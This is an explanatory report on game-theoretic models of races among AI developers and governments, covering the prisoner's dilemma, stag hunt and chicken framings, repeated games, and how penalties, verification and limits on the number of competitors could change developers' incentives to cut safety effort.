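# Can Democratic Regulation Prevent a Race to the Bottom in AI? The Game-Theoretic Arguments

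## What is a race to the bottom in AI?

In a race to the bottom on AI safety, the companies and laboratories that build the most capable AI models ("developers") each reduce their safety effort because their rivals do or may, and all of them end up worse off than if they had all shown restraint. Safety effort covers testing a model before release, securing it against attack and misuse, studying its likely effects on society and, if the results are bad, delaying or abandoning it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, offers a way to analyze these races. They matter to lawmakers because developers who would all prefer to be careful may each decide that care would put them at too great a disadvantage, and a rule that binds all of them could secure the common restraint that none of them can bring about alone.

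*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how a race to the bottom could happen. All three worked at OpenAI, an AI developer, at the time. If one company spends less on safety to move faster, its expected position in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut their own safety spending. Once they all have, the companies are in roughly the same order as before, but every system is more dangerous. In the worst case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worthwhile. The argument assumes a first-mover advantage, meaning an extra gain from being first to build or release a system. Askell and colleagues concede that there may not be one, because a company that enters late can copy the leader's research and knows more about the market.

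### Why developers spend too little on safety

Careful development costs money and takes time, and the delay is worse than the expense where being first is valuable. The developer bears nearly all of this burden, while the benefit spreads much more widely. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the buyer, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no part in the purchase. Economists call harm to these third parties a negative externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it because the victims are not customers who can take their money elsewhere.

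The problem is acute in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI's harms are often diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. They also often fall on outsiders. For example, when someone uses a model to make intimate images of a person without consent, the person in the image is harmed. Customers can rarely judge how safe a model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. The threat of lawsuits does not fully cover the largest disasters either, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and has no financial stake in losses beyond that point.

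The public goods game is a standard way to put numbers on this. Each player either keeps an endowment or contributes it to a pool, which is multiplied by a fixed factor and split evenly among all players, including those who contributed nothing. If ten developers each have one unit of money, and safety spending produces benefits worth three times its cost, a developer that spends its unit gets back 0.3 from its own contribution and so loses 0.7, whatever the other nine do. Yet each developer ends up with 3 units if they all spend, compared with 1 if none do.

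A developer with no rivals would still be less careful than the public would like, because some of the harm it risks would fall on outsiders. Rivalry makes this worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how fast developers go and separates three sources of pressure to race: discounting of the future, the fact that others share the hazard, and the contest to be first. A remedy aimed at one of these may leave the others in place.

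A race to the bottom on safety leaves safety below what the public would want and also below what the developers would choose if they could choose together. A price war also hurts the companies in it, which would all earn more if they all stopped, but it benefits their customers. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early too, yet they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability law and market pressure already make drug companies pay for more of their failures, and together raise the "bottom" to a tolerable level. They do not test this conjecture.

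### Developers under a government, governments under nobody

The race takes place both among developers and among governments. Developers in one country compete under a government that can pass laws, send inspectors and impose fines. Governments have no common authority above them, so any agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must gain by keeping it.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries that each want to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. For simplicity, the model treats each country as a single player whose companies follow its lead, though the paper acknowledges that the real situation consists of overlapping races among states,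 firms and researchers. The domestic and international races also affect each other. A government may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its own developers if it thinks other countries will not adopt comparable ones. A legislature with full power to stop the race at home may therefore choose not to because of the race abroad.

People also use "race to the bottom" to describe governments weakening their rules to attract or keep companies, which this report calls undercutting. Developers in a race cut safety work to be first, while governments that undercut one another relax rules to get the jobs and tax revenue a developer brings. Even two friendly governments with no strategic rivalry could undercut each other over where a single company puts its offices. Askell and colleagues raise the possibility of undercutting in AI because companies in this field can generally relocate easily.

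### The game in one table

Two developers, A and B, can each cooperate (keep to the safe course) or defect (depart from it for a private advantage). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S. Here, T (temptation) is the 5 a player gets for defecting alone, R (reward) is the 3 each player gets when both cooperate, P (punishment) is the 1 each gets when both defect, and S (sucker) is the 0 a player gets for cooperating alone.

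In the table, if B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in either case, and so does B, so both defect and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. Any game with T > R > P > S is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells who each do better by confessing, although both would do better if both kept silent.

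Joint defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, which seems to be why the game interested Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the RAND Corporation mathematicians who devised it in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they thought the game counted against treating Nash equilibria as the natural solutions of games.

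Small changes to the payoffs produce different games. If T falls from 5 to 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Both players prefer the first, but each has reason to cooperate only if they trust the other to do the same.

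Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight at each other. In this game, T is 5 again and joint defection is a disaster worth −5 to each player. Each player now does best by being cautious against a reckless rival and reckless against a cautious one, so in equilibrium one player gives way and the other profits.

People disagree about which of these games the AI race resembles, and it may resemble several. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match 604 multi-actor AI risks to six standard games. The model was told to be inclusive, and it matched the average risk to three games.

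### What changes when the game repeats

Developers release one model after another, so each can respond to what the others did last time. This can let them escape the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B each cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. A developer that breaks the cooperation now gets 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, whereas continued cooperation gives it 3 every round.

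Whether the breach is worth it depends on how much a player cares about later rounds. The discount factor, written δ, measures this: it is the value today of a payoff of 1 that arrives one round later, from 0 (the player does not care about it at all) to 1 (the player values it fully). Cooperation forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). A breach in the first round is worth 5 + δ + δ² and so on, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

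$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

At exactly 0.5, cooperation and a breach are both worth 6. At 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and a breach 9. At 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and a breach about 5.4, so the agreement collapses at once. The numerator of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the gap between the best payoff a cheat can get and the payoff it gets afterwards. The threat is believable because, once both sides are defecting, neither gains by going back to cooperation alone.

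The result depends on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy in AI. The first is that each player sees what the other did. Punishment cannot deter a breach that nobody notices, as Abraham and colleagues point out about rival states. With safety work, it may not even be clear what counts as a breach. A company can cut its testing by a tenth, or run the same tests less thoroughly, and its rivals may have no clear threshold for responding.

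The other assumption is that the game has no known end. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, since neither can retaliate afterward. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people defect less than this argument predicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

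A race that might end at any time undermines cooperation less than one with a known end date, but still undermines it. Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as a one-time event that ends the race at an unknown date. The chance that the race will end has the same mathematical effect as impatience. Suppose a developer values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the race will still be on then. If nothing after the end depends on how the developer behaves now, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, just enough for cooperation in the table. At a 50 percent chance, the factor is 0.45, and the developer does better by cheating. A belief that the decisive breakthrough is close can therefore end cooperation between developers even if their payoffs and patience have not changed.

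Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because permanent defection by both sides remains an equilibrium however patient they are. Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many experiments and found that cooperation was more likely to arise when, in theory, an equilibrium can support it. People also seem to watch one another as the theory requires. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) took account of their opponent's previous move, but they also took more risks when they were behind, a response that is not part of grim trigger.

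### What a law can change

Under democratic regulation, an elected legislature or a body answerable to it makes binding rules, which public authorities and courts enforce. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is an example. A company's own safety policy does not qualify, nor does a pledge that companies sign at a government's invitation. Such a law can change the payoff for defecting, what players know, what they expect of each other, and who may play.

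Regulation changes a developer's payoffs by either removing the option of underinvesting in safety or making it less rewarding. A developer considering cheating faces an expected penalty, which is the probability that the authorities detect and punish the cheating multiplied by the size of the punishment. This penalty reduces the developer's payoff from cheating whether or not its rival also cheats. How large the penalty must be to deter cheating depends on how much the developer would gain from it.

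Rules on information require developers to report what they have tested or to let inspectors in. Players in the repeated game will keep restraining themselves only if they can see breaches, so such rules could support restraint even without large fines. They would also help the regulator, who may otherwise know too little about a system's risks and set limits that are too loose or too strict.

A's expectations about B affect its best choice in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's cooperating. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the table, A expects 3p from cooperation and 5p + (1 − p) from defection. Defection is better at every value of p, so reassuring A that B will cooperate doesn't help. In the stag hunt with T at 2, A expects 3p from cooperation and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from defection, so A should cooperate if p is above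 one half. A law that merely convinced each developer that the others would probably comply could then be enough, with hardly any need for punishment.

A government can also decide who takes part. It can require a licence to train the largest models, for example, or keep key inputs away from foreign rivals, as successive American administrations have tried to do with export controls and investment restrictions. The number of developers affects the incentives of those who remain. If the public goods example had two developers instead of ten, and the benefits of safety spending were still three times its cost, each developer would get back 1.5 for every unit it spent. Both would then have reason to spend on safety without being required to, but the field would be limited to two companies.

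## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Researchers have built some models that support treating the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma and others that support treating it as a stag hunt. Trust between rivals can end the race if it is a stag hunt, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma, so a law would have to do different things in the two cases.

### Two countries and a first-mover prize

Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation make the case for a prisoner's dilemma with a model of two countries. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which shifts resources from reducing risk to making progress. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B, for adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to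 x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents dangers such as loss of control of the system, its misuse to make weapons, and war between great powers.

A country that accelerates while its rival stays on the baseline gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better odds of being first, and pays c. Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

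$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c.$$

If the rival accelerates, both countries bear c anyway, so staying on the baseline only reduces a country's chance of being first. Accelerating is therefore always the best reply to acceleration.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so that accelerating alone is worth 20 before the cost. The payoffs to one country are then:

| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerates alone** | 70 | 50 |
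| **Both stay on the baseline** | 60 | 60 |
| **Both accelerate** | 50 | 30 |
| **Stays on the baseline alone** | 30 | 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a cost of 10 but a stag hunt with a cost of 30, because then neither country wants to accelerate unless the other does. The paper's title refers to a prisoner's dilemma, but the paper claims only that the race is one if both countries believe the benefits of being first outweigh the risks.

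In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The chance that it does not arrive in a given round is p, and in each such round the countries earn interim returns from the AI they already have. Each earns C if both are on the baseline and G if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. If each country has to pick one strategy and keep to it, joint restraint is an equilibrium when

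$$\frac{1-p}{p}\Big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\Big] < C-F.$$

In a prisoner's dilemma, the left side is positive, so each country would have to earn more per round under joint restraint than by accelerating alone. That seems unlikely where companies make money by releasing better models sooner.

Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can react to each other. Under grim trigger, where a single breach leads both to accelerate from then on, the condition becomes

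$$c+\frac{p}{1-p}(C-G) > (1-p)(0.5-x)(A-B)+p(F-G).$$

If the interim returns are all equal, the condition reduces to c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). Cheating improves a player's odds for only one round, because its rival then accelerates too, but it makes the cost c certain. In the example with a cost of 10, restraint holds if the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below one half. The same payoffs that make cooperation impossible in a single round therefore allow it when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

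The model probably makes cooperation look easier than it is, because it assumes that acceleration affects which country gets AGI but not when it arrives. If acceleration also brought AGI closer, a country that cheated would be more likely to win before its rival could respond.

Root is more pessimistic about the effect of repeating the game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also published by RAND. Root starts with a one-shot game between the United States and China in which cooperation would give the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. In this model, repeating the game or allowing pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. In both RAND models, the case for cooperation depends heavily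 on how dangerous the players think the race is.

### A race that could kill everyone

The case against the prisoner's dilemma starts from that danger. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) begins with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs 1, and a player with more weapons than the other takes 10 from it. A player that builds alone gets 9, so each player builds. Grace then supposes that any building carries a 50% chance of destroying everything. A lone builder now expects −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get if neither built. But if the rival builds, a player expects −6 from building and −10 from abstaining. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, which makes the game a stag hunt. With these payoffs, the change from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt happens at a 45% chance of destruction. Above 90%, a player should not build even if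 its rival does.

A philosophy teacher gave a more general threshold in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. Two sides choose whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, or to pause. If both pause, each gets 0. A side that wins the race and keeps control of its system gains W. With probability q, the winner loses control and both sides suffer a catastrophe of size D. A side that builds while the other pauses therefore expects (1 − q)W − qD. Pausing together is stable when this is no better than 0:

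$$(1-q)W-qD\le 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q\ge\frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The essay replies to people such as Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By this formula, Ash would be right only if the benefit of winning were greater than the harm of catastrophe.

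In the table below, W is 10 and D is 90. Losing to a rival who keeps control has a payoff of −10, following the essay's assumption that this is as bad as winning is good.

| Chance of losing control (q) | Build alone | Both pause | Both build | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a stag hunt. In every row, building is the best reply to a rival who builds, so both sides could end up racing even at 20%.

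Just above the 10% threshold, an agreement to pause is possible in theory, but a small doubt about the other side would end it. At exactly 10%, building alone is worth as much as pausing together, so a side should pause only if it is certain the other will. At higher risks, the essay's payoffs imply that a side should pause only if it believes the chance of the other pausing is at least (1 − q)W/(qD). That minimum is about 81% when the risk q is 12%, 44% when it is 20%, and 11% when it is 50%.

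Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They grant two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put their survival first. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The system would also have to improve very quickly to give such an advantage, and methods of controlling it might not keep up. Even if its owners kept control, they could use it to seize power at home, so a democracy that won the race might not remain one. These dangers reduce the value of winning and add to the risk of catastrophe.

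Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect. In their illustrative table, with two entries swapped to match their text, joint restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

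In another example from the same paper, holding back requires much more trust. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, an outcome it considers as bad as extinction, so it races. With these figures, it would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would as well. Katzke and Futerman made up both sets of numbers to illustrate their argument, but the gap between 11% and 90% suggests that an agreement could be easy or hard to reach even if the race is a stag hunt.

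### When the players disagree about the danger

Both the RAND model and the essay assume that the two sides agree on the risks. Suppose instead that A puts the chance of losing control at 20% and B puts it at 2%, with the payoffs otherwise as in the table above. If A pauses, B expects 8 from building and 0 from pausing. If A builds, B expects −1.8 from building and −11.6 from pausing. B therefore builds either way. A would rather pause if B did too, but if it knows what B believes, it will expect B to build. A then expects −18 from building and −26 from pausing, so it also builds, even though only B is in a prisoner's dilemma.

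The least worried player can thus decide the outcome for everyone, and the more players there are, the more likely it is that one of them is not worried enough. If ten developers judged the risk independently, and each had a 90% chance of putting it above the threshold, all ten would do so only about 35% of the time. But developers read much of the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so their views are not really independent. Shared evidence of danger or shared reassurance could move them all to the same side of the threshold.

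*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the people in charge are already worried enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. The last two statements are too vague to support the paper's claim, because a 1% risk is also not zero but is well below the 10% threshold that applies if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, at or below that threshold.

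The essay uses the same risk, q, for a lone builder and for two sides in a race, but the risk may also depend on what the rival does. A builder whose rival has paused is under less pressure to hurry and could use some of its lead to work on safety. If this cut the risk from 20% to 8%, building alone would be worth 2, so pausing together would no longer be stable. The game would change from a stag hunt to chicken, because a side whose rival was building would now do better by pausing (−16.4) than by building too (−18). A pause could therefore make cheating safer and so more attractive. But a side that cheated in secret would have fewer outsiders checking its work, which could raise the risk.

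### What winning is worth and what losing costs

The threshold also depends on the size of the prize. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a person who expects to die of old age might see superintelligence as their only chance of living much longer. For someone like that, a pause is also a serious loss, and catastrophe might bring forward a death they already expected. Others might count lasting control over the future as part of the prize. If W rose to equal D, the threshold would be 50%, and if W were ten times D, it would be 91%. The essay's author replied that government officials do not consider life extension in these decisions, but accepted that the heads of AI companies might.

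A company's leaders and the public can be in different games because their payoffs differ. Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a great deal. If the people racing get most of the gains from winning but bear only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe, they may do best to race at a level of risk that would make the public want a pause.

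Losing the race need not be a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models the choice between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence, includes a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the loser remains safe. A milder loss doesn't change the threshold W/(W + D), because that formula compares a joint pause with building alone, and a side that builds alone can't lose the race. But it does let a side pause with less confidence that its rival will pause too. If the harm from losing is 2 instead of 10 and the risk is 20%, a side needs to be only 32% sure that its rival will pause, down from 44%.

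Milder losses also make another game, called Deadlock, possible when the risk is low. With a loss of 2 and a risk below about 4%, both sides prefer racing together to pausing together, so there is no dilemma. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is a Deadlock, because two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. The dilemma in that game comes from risk that builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect a total of 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Joint safety is better for them only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%.

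An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that losing the race would be worse than catastrophe for states that would rather risk mutual destruction than lose their sovereignty. It concludes that trust cannot stop the race. If the payoff is −100 for losing and −90 for catastrophe, a joint pause is still stable at a 20% risk of catastrophe, but each side would have to be about 81% sure that the other would pause. Fear of losing therefore does not turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it could make a joint pause very hard to reach.

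The essay also assumes that only the winner's system matters, because the first superintelligence could stop any later one. If the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, a second builder would add to the danger. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of escaping control, independently of the other, and either failure is fatal to both sides. The chance of disaster when both build is then 36%. If one side builds, building is worth −32.4 to the other and pausing is worth −26. Each side should pause whatever the other does. With W at 10 and D at 90, this holds at any risk above about 11%, which leaves almost no range in which the game is a stag hunt. If both sides used similar methods, however, their systems would probably fail in the same circumstances, and the second builder would add less risk.

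A similar change can turn the RAND model into a game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues assume that the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, but acknowledge that it might be higher if both do. If the cost in the earlier example were 10 when one country accelerated and 35 when both did, each country would want to accelerate if its rival held back and hold back if its rival accelerated.

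Even when its rival races, a player may do better not to if safety research benefits both. In another of Grace's models, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of a player's safety work also makes the rival's system safer. The player does best to put all its effort into safety and give up any chance of winning, even though an uncontrolled system has only a 7% chance of causing doom. It gains more from making the rival's system safer than from winning with an unsafe one. Grace describes these models as flawed and sensitive to their inputs, and uses them mainly to show that the case for racing is less obvious than it seems.

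### What each diagnosis asks of a law

Lawmakers cannot tell which game developers are playing just by watching them race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes between people racing and incentives that reward racing. Developers would race in a prisoner's dilemma, but they might also race in a stag hunt if they distrust each other, or, if they misjudge the danger, in a game where caution is the better choice.

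In a prisoner's dilemma, the law has to change the payoffs. In the RAND example with a cost of 10, a country that accelerates alone ends up 10 better off than under joint restraint. An expected penalty slightly above 10 removes that gain, but a country would still do better to accelerate if its rival did, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Only a penalty above 20 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. No authority above countries can impose such a penalty, but a government could impose one on two developers with the same payoffs.

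In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is already stable, and the law has to make each side believe the other will hold back. With a cost of 30 in the RAND example, each side would hold back if it were at least two-thirds sure that the other would too. Inspections and reporting requirements could provide that confidence. Katzke and Futerman distinguish such verification from commitment, which changes a player's payoffs. Verification leaves the payoffs unchanged, but a player who can see its rival holding back no longer has a reason to race.

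Penalties have an advantage over assurance when lawmakers are unsure which game they face, because a penalty strong enough for a prisoner's dilemma also works in a stag hunt, while assurance alone fails in a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty can also restrain a developer that thinks the danger is small. B, which put the risk at 2%, gained 8 by building while A paused, so an expected penalty above 8 would deter it even if it still put the risk at 2%.

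The same developers may also play different games over different decisions. Cobben and colleagues associate races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. A law might then need heavy penalties for training a forbidden model, while for test procedures it might need little more than a common standard and regular reporting.

Developers in either game would gain from a rule that reliably bound them all, so they have some reason to support one. In Deadlock they would oppose even a perfectly enforced rule, because they prefer the race. The case for regulation would then rest entirely on the harm the race does to people outside it.

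## When does competition make developers less careful?

In the previous section's games, each side could only race or hold back. In practice, a developer decides how many weeks to spend on testing, how many researchers to put on safety and how early to release. Models that treat care as a matter of degree can show how it changes with the number of rivals, the size of the prize and what each developer knows. In most of these models, a developer with a rival takes more risks than one without. Adding more rivals increases the risk further in some models but not in others.

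### From rivalry to risk

A made-up example, simpler than any published model, shows how rivalry creates risk. Each of n developers chooses a speed s between 0 and 1. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total speed, so one that goes twice as fast as its only rival wins two times in three. The winner's system is safe with probability 1 − s. A developer gets 1 if it wins with a safe system and 0 otherwise. If its rivals' speeds add up to R, it expects

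$$\frac{s(1-s)}{s+R}.$$

Going faster makes a win more likely but also makes it more likely that the win ends in disaster. The best speed balances the two effects, which happens when (1 − 2s)(s + R) = s(1 − s). If all the developers are alike, R is (n − 1)s, and the equilibrium is

$$s=\frac{n-1}{2n-1}.$$

The risk of disaster equals this speed. It is 33% with two developers, 40% with three and 44% with five, and it approaches 50% as the number grows. A developer with no rivals would win at any speed, so it would go as slowly as possible. Most of the increase in risk therefore comes from adding a second developer.

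With five developers, each has an 11% chance of winning safely, and the risk of disaster is 44%. If all five kept to a speed of 0.1, each developer's chance would rise to 18% and the risk of disaster would fall to 10%. But one developer could then raise its own chance to 30% by increasing its speed to 0.35 while the others stayed at 0.1.

In this simplified example, the developers are identical, choose only once and know nothing about each other's progress. A disaster, whether their own or a rival's, is no worse for them than losing the race. Changing these assumptions can reverse the results.

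### Skill, enmity and information

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Unlike in the simple example, a rival's success can be worth something to a team. The teams' enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as disaster.

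The risk falls as skill matters more to the outcome (a higher μ), because cutting corners then gains a team little. The risk rises with enmity between teams. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the risk is 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en, and zero otherwise, where e is the level of enmity and n is the number of teams. With five teams and μ = 2, the risk is 60% at full enmity (e = 1) and 20% at half (e = 0.5).

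More surprisingly, information about skill can make the race more dangerous. With μ at 2 and full enmity, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has reason to cut safety to move faster. If everyone's skill is public, a leader with a close rival also cuts safety to stay ahead. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With enmity at one half and μ at 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

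In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about who is ahead does harm, which complicates the case for disclosure rules. The teams in that model choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to enforce an agreement. In a repeated game, developers need to see whether their rivals are keeping to safe practices, but a test for dangerous capabilities can reveal both this and who is ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. Secrecy about progress may therefore reduce the danger when nobody is trying to restrain the race, but undermine an agreement to slow down.

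### Racing at a loss

A developer may also suffer from a disaster that a rival causes. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

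They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical point, firms stop expecting to gain from achieving AGI and expect it to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway. The reason, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

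The simple example produces something similar if a disaster costs every developer 1, whoever causes it. The equilibrium speed becomes (n − 1)/(3n − 1), with these results:

| Developers | Risk of disaster | Each one's payoff from racing | Payoff from dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.27 |

With four or more developers, all of them would be better off without a race. None of them wants to drop out alone, because the others would carry on and the one that dropped out would still face most of the danger. The shared loss makes everyone more careful than before, but not careful enough to make the race worth having.

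Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, applies the theory of investment under uncertainty to this problem. Under that theory, a firm should normally delay when the outlook is very uncertain, because waiting lets it avoid a bad investment. In a race where ruin is shared and equally likely whoever moves first, waiting no longer protects the firm in this way.

Racing at a loss could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development. Bueno de Mesquita suggested to UChicago Harris that it could also explain why they ask for rules that would bind every firm. In the model, such requests can be in a firm's interest, but that does not prove that a particular executive is sincere.

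In the model, giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical number, because each can spend more on safety as well as on capability, but raises the risk when the number is above it. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A regulator would need to know whether the industry was above or below the critical number, which presumably depends on what firms privately expect to gain from winning and lose in a catastrophe.

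Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect a public AI project that puts safety before speed to offer a safer route to AGI and make private firms more cautious. The second effect is not guaranteed, because a public project that could not win the race would do little to restrain private developers. In the original version of the simple example, suppose a public project joins two private developers and keeps its speed at 0.1. The private developers go slightly faster, at 0.36 instead of 0.33, and the overall risk barely falls, from 33.3% to 32.8%.

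### Is a second rival worse than a tenth?

By contrast, an earlier paper by one of the same economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful. In the model, each competitor chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted system.

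A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival gives up part of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level of restriction, and the player keenest to win determines how strict it can be. Let N be the number of players, π the value that the keenest player puts on winning, measured against a loss of 1 from catastrophe, and α a measure of how reliably the stronger technology wins. The temptation to loosen restrictions is then

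$$\frac{\alpha\pi(N-1)}{N(N+\pi)}.$$

A level of restriction can last only if the temptation to relax it is no greater than a measure of how steeply the risk rises beyond it. With α at 1 and π at 0.5, the temptation falls from 0.10 with two players to 0.07 with five. But if the prize is larger, so that winning is worth four times as much as avoiding catastrophe, the temptation rises from 0.33 with two players to 0.38 with three, then starts to fall. By this formula, the temptation is highest with two players only if the keenest player values winning less than avoiding catastrophe. If α is high enough, all players drop every restriction they can, even for a trivial prize.

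The simple example and Polborn's model lead to different conclusions because they make different assumptions about when a developer's recklessness harms it. In the example, recklessness hurts the developer only if it wins. With more rivals, it wins less often, so it worries less about the safety of its system. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than the others endangers itself whether it wins or loses. More rivals do not reduce that danger, but they make a small step less likely to change who wins, so the player has less reason to take it.

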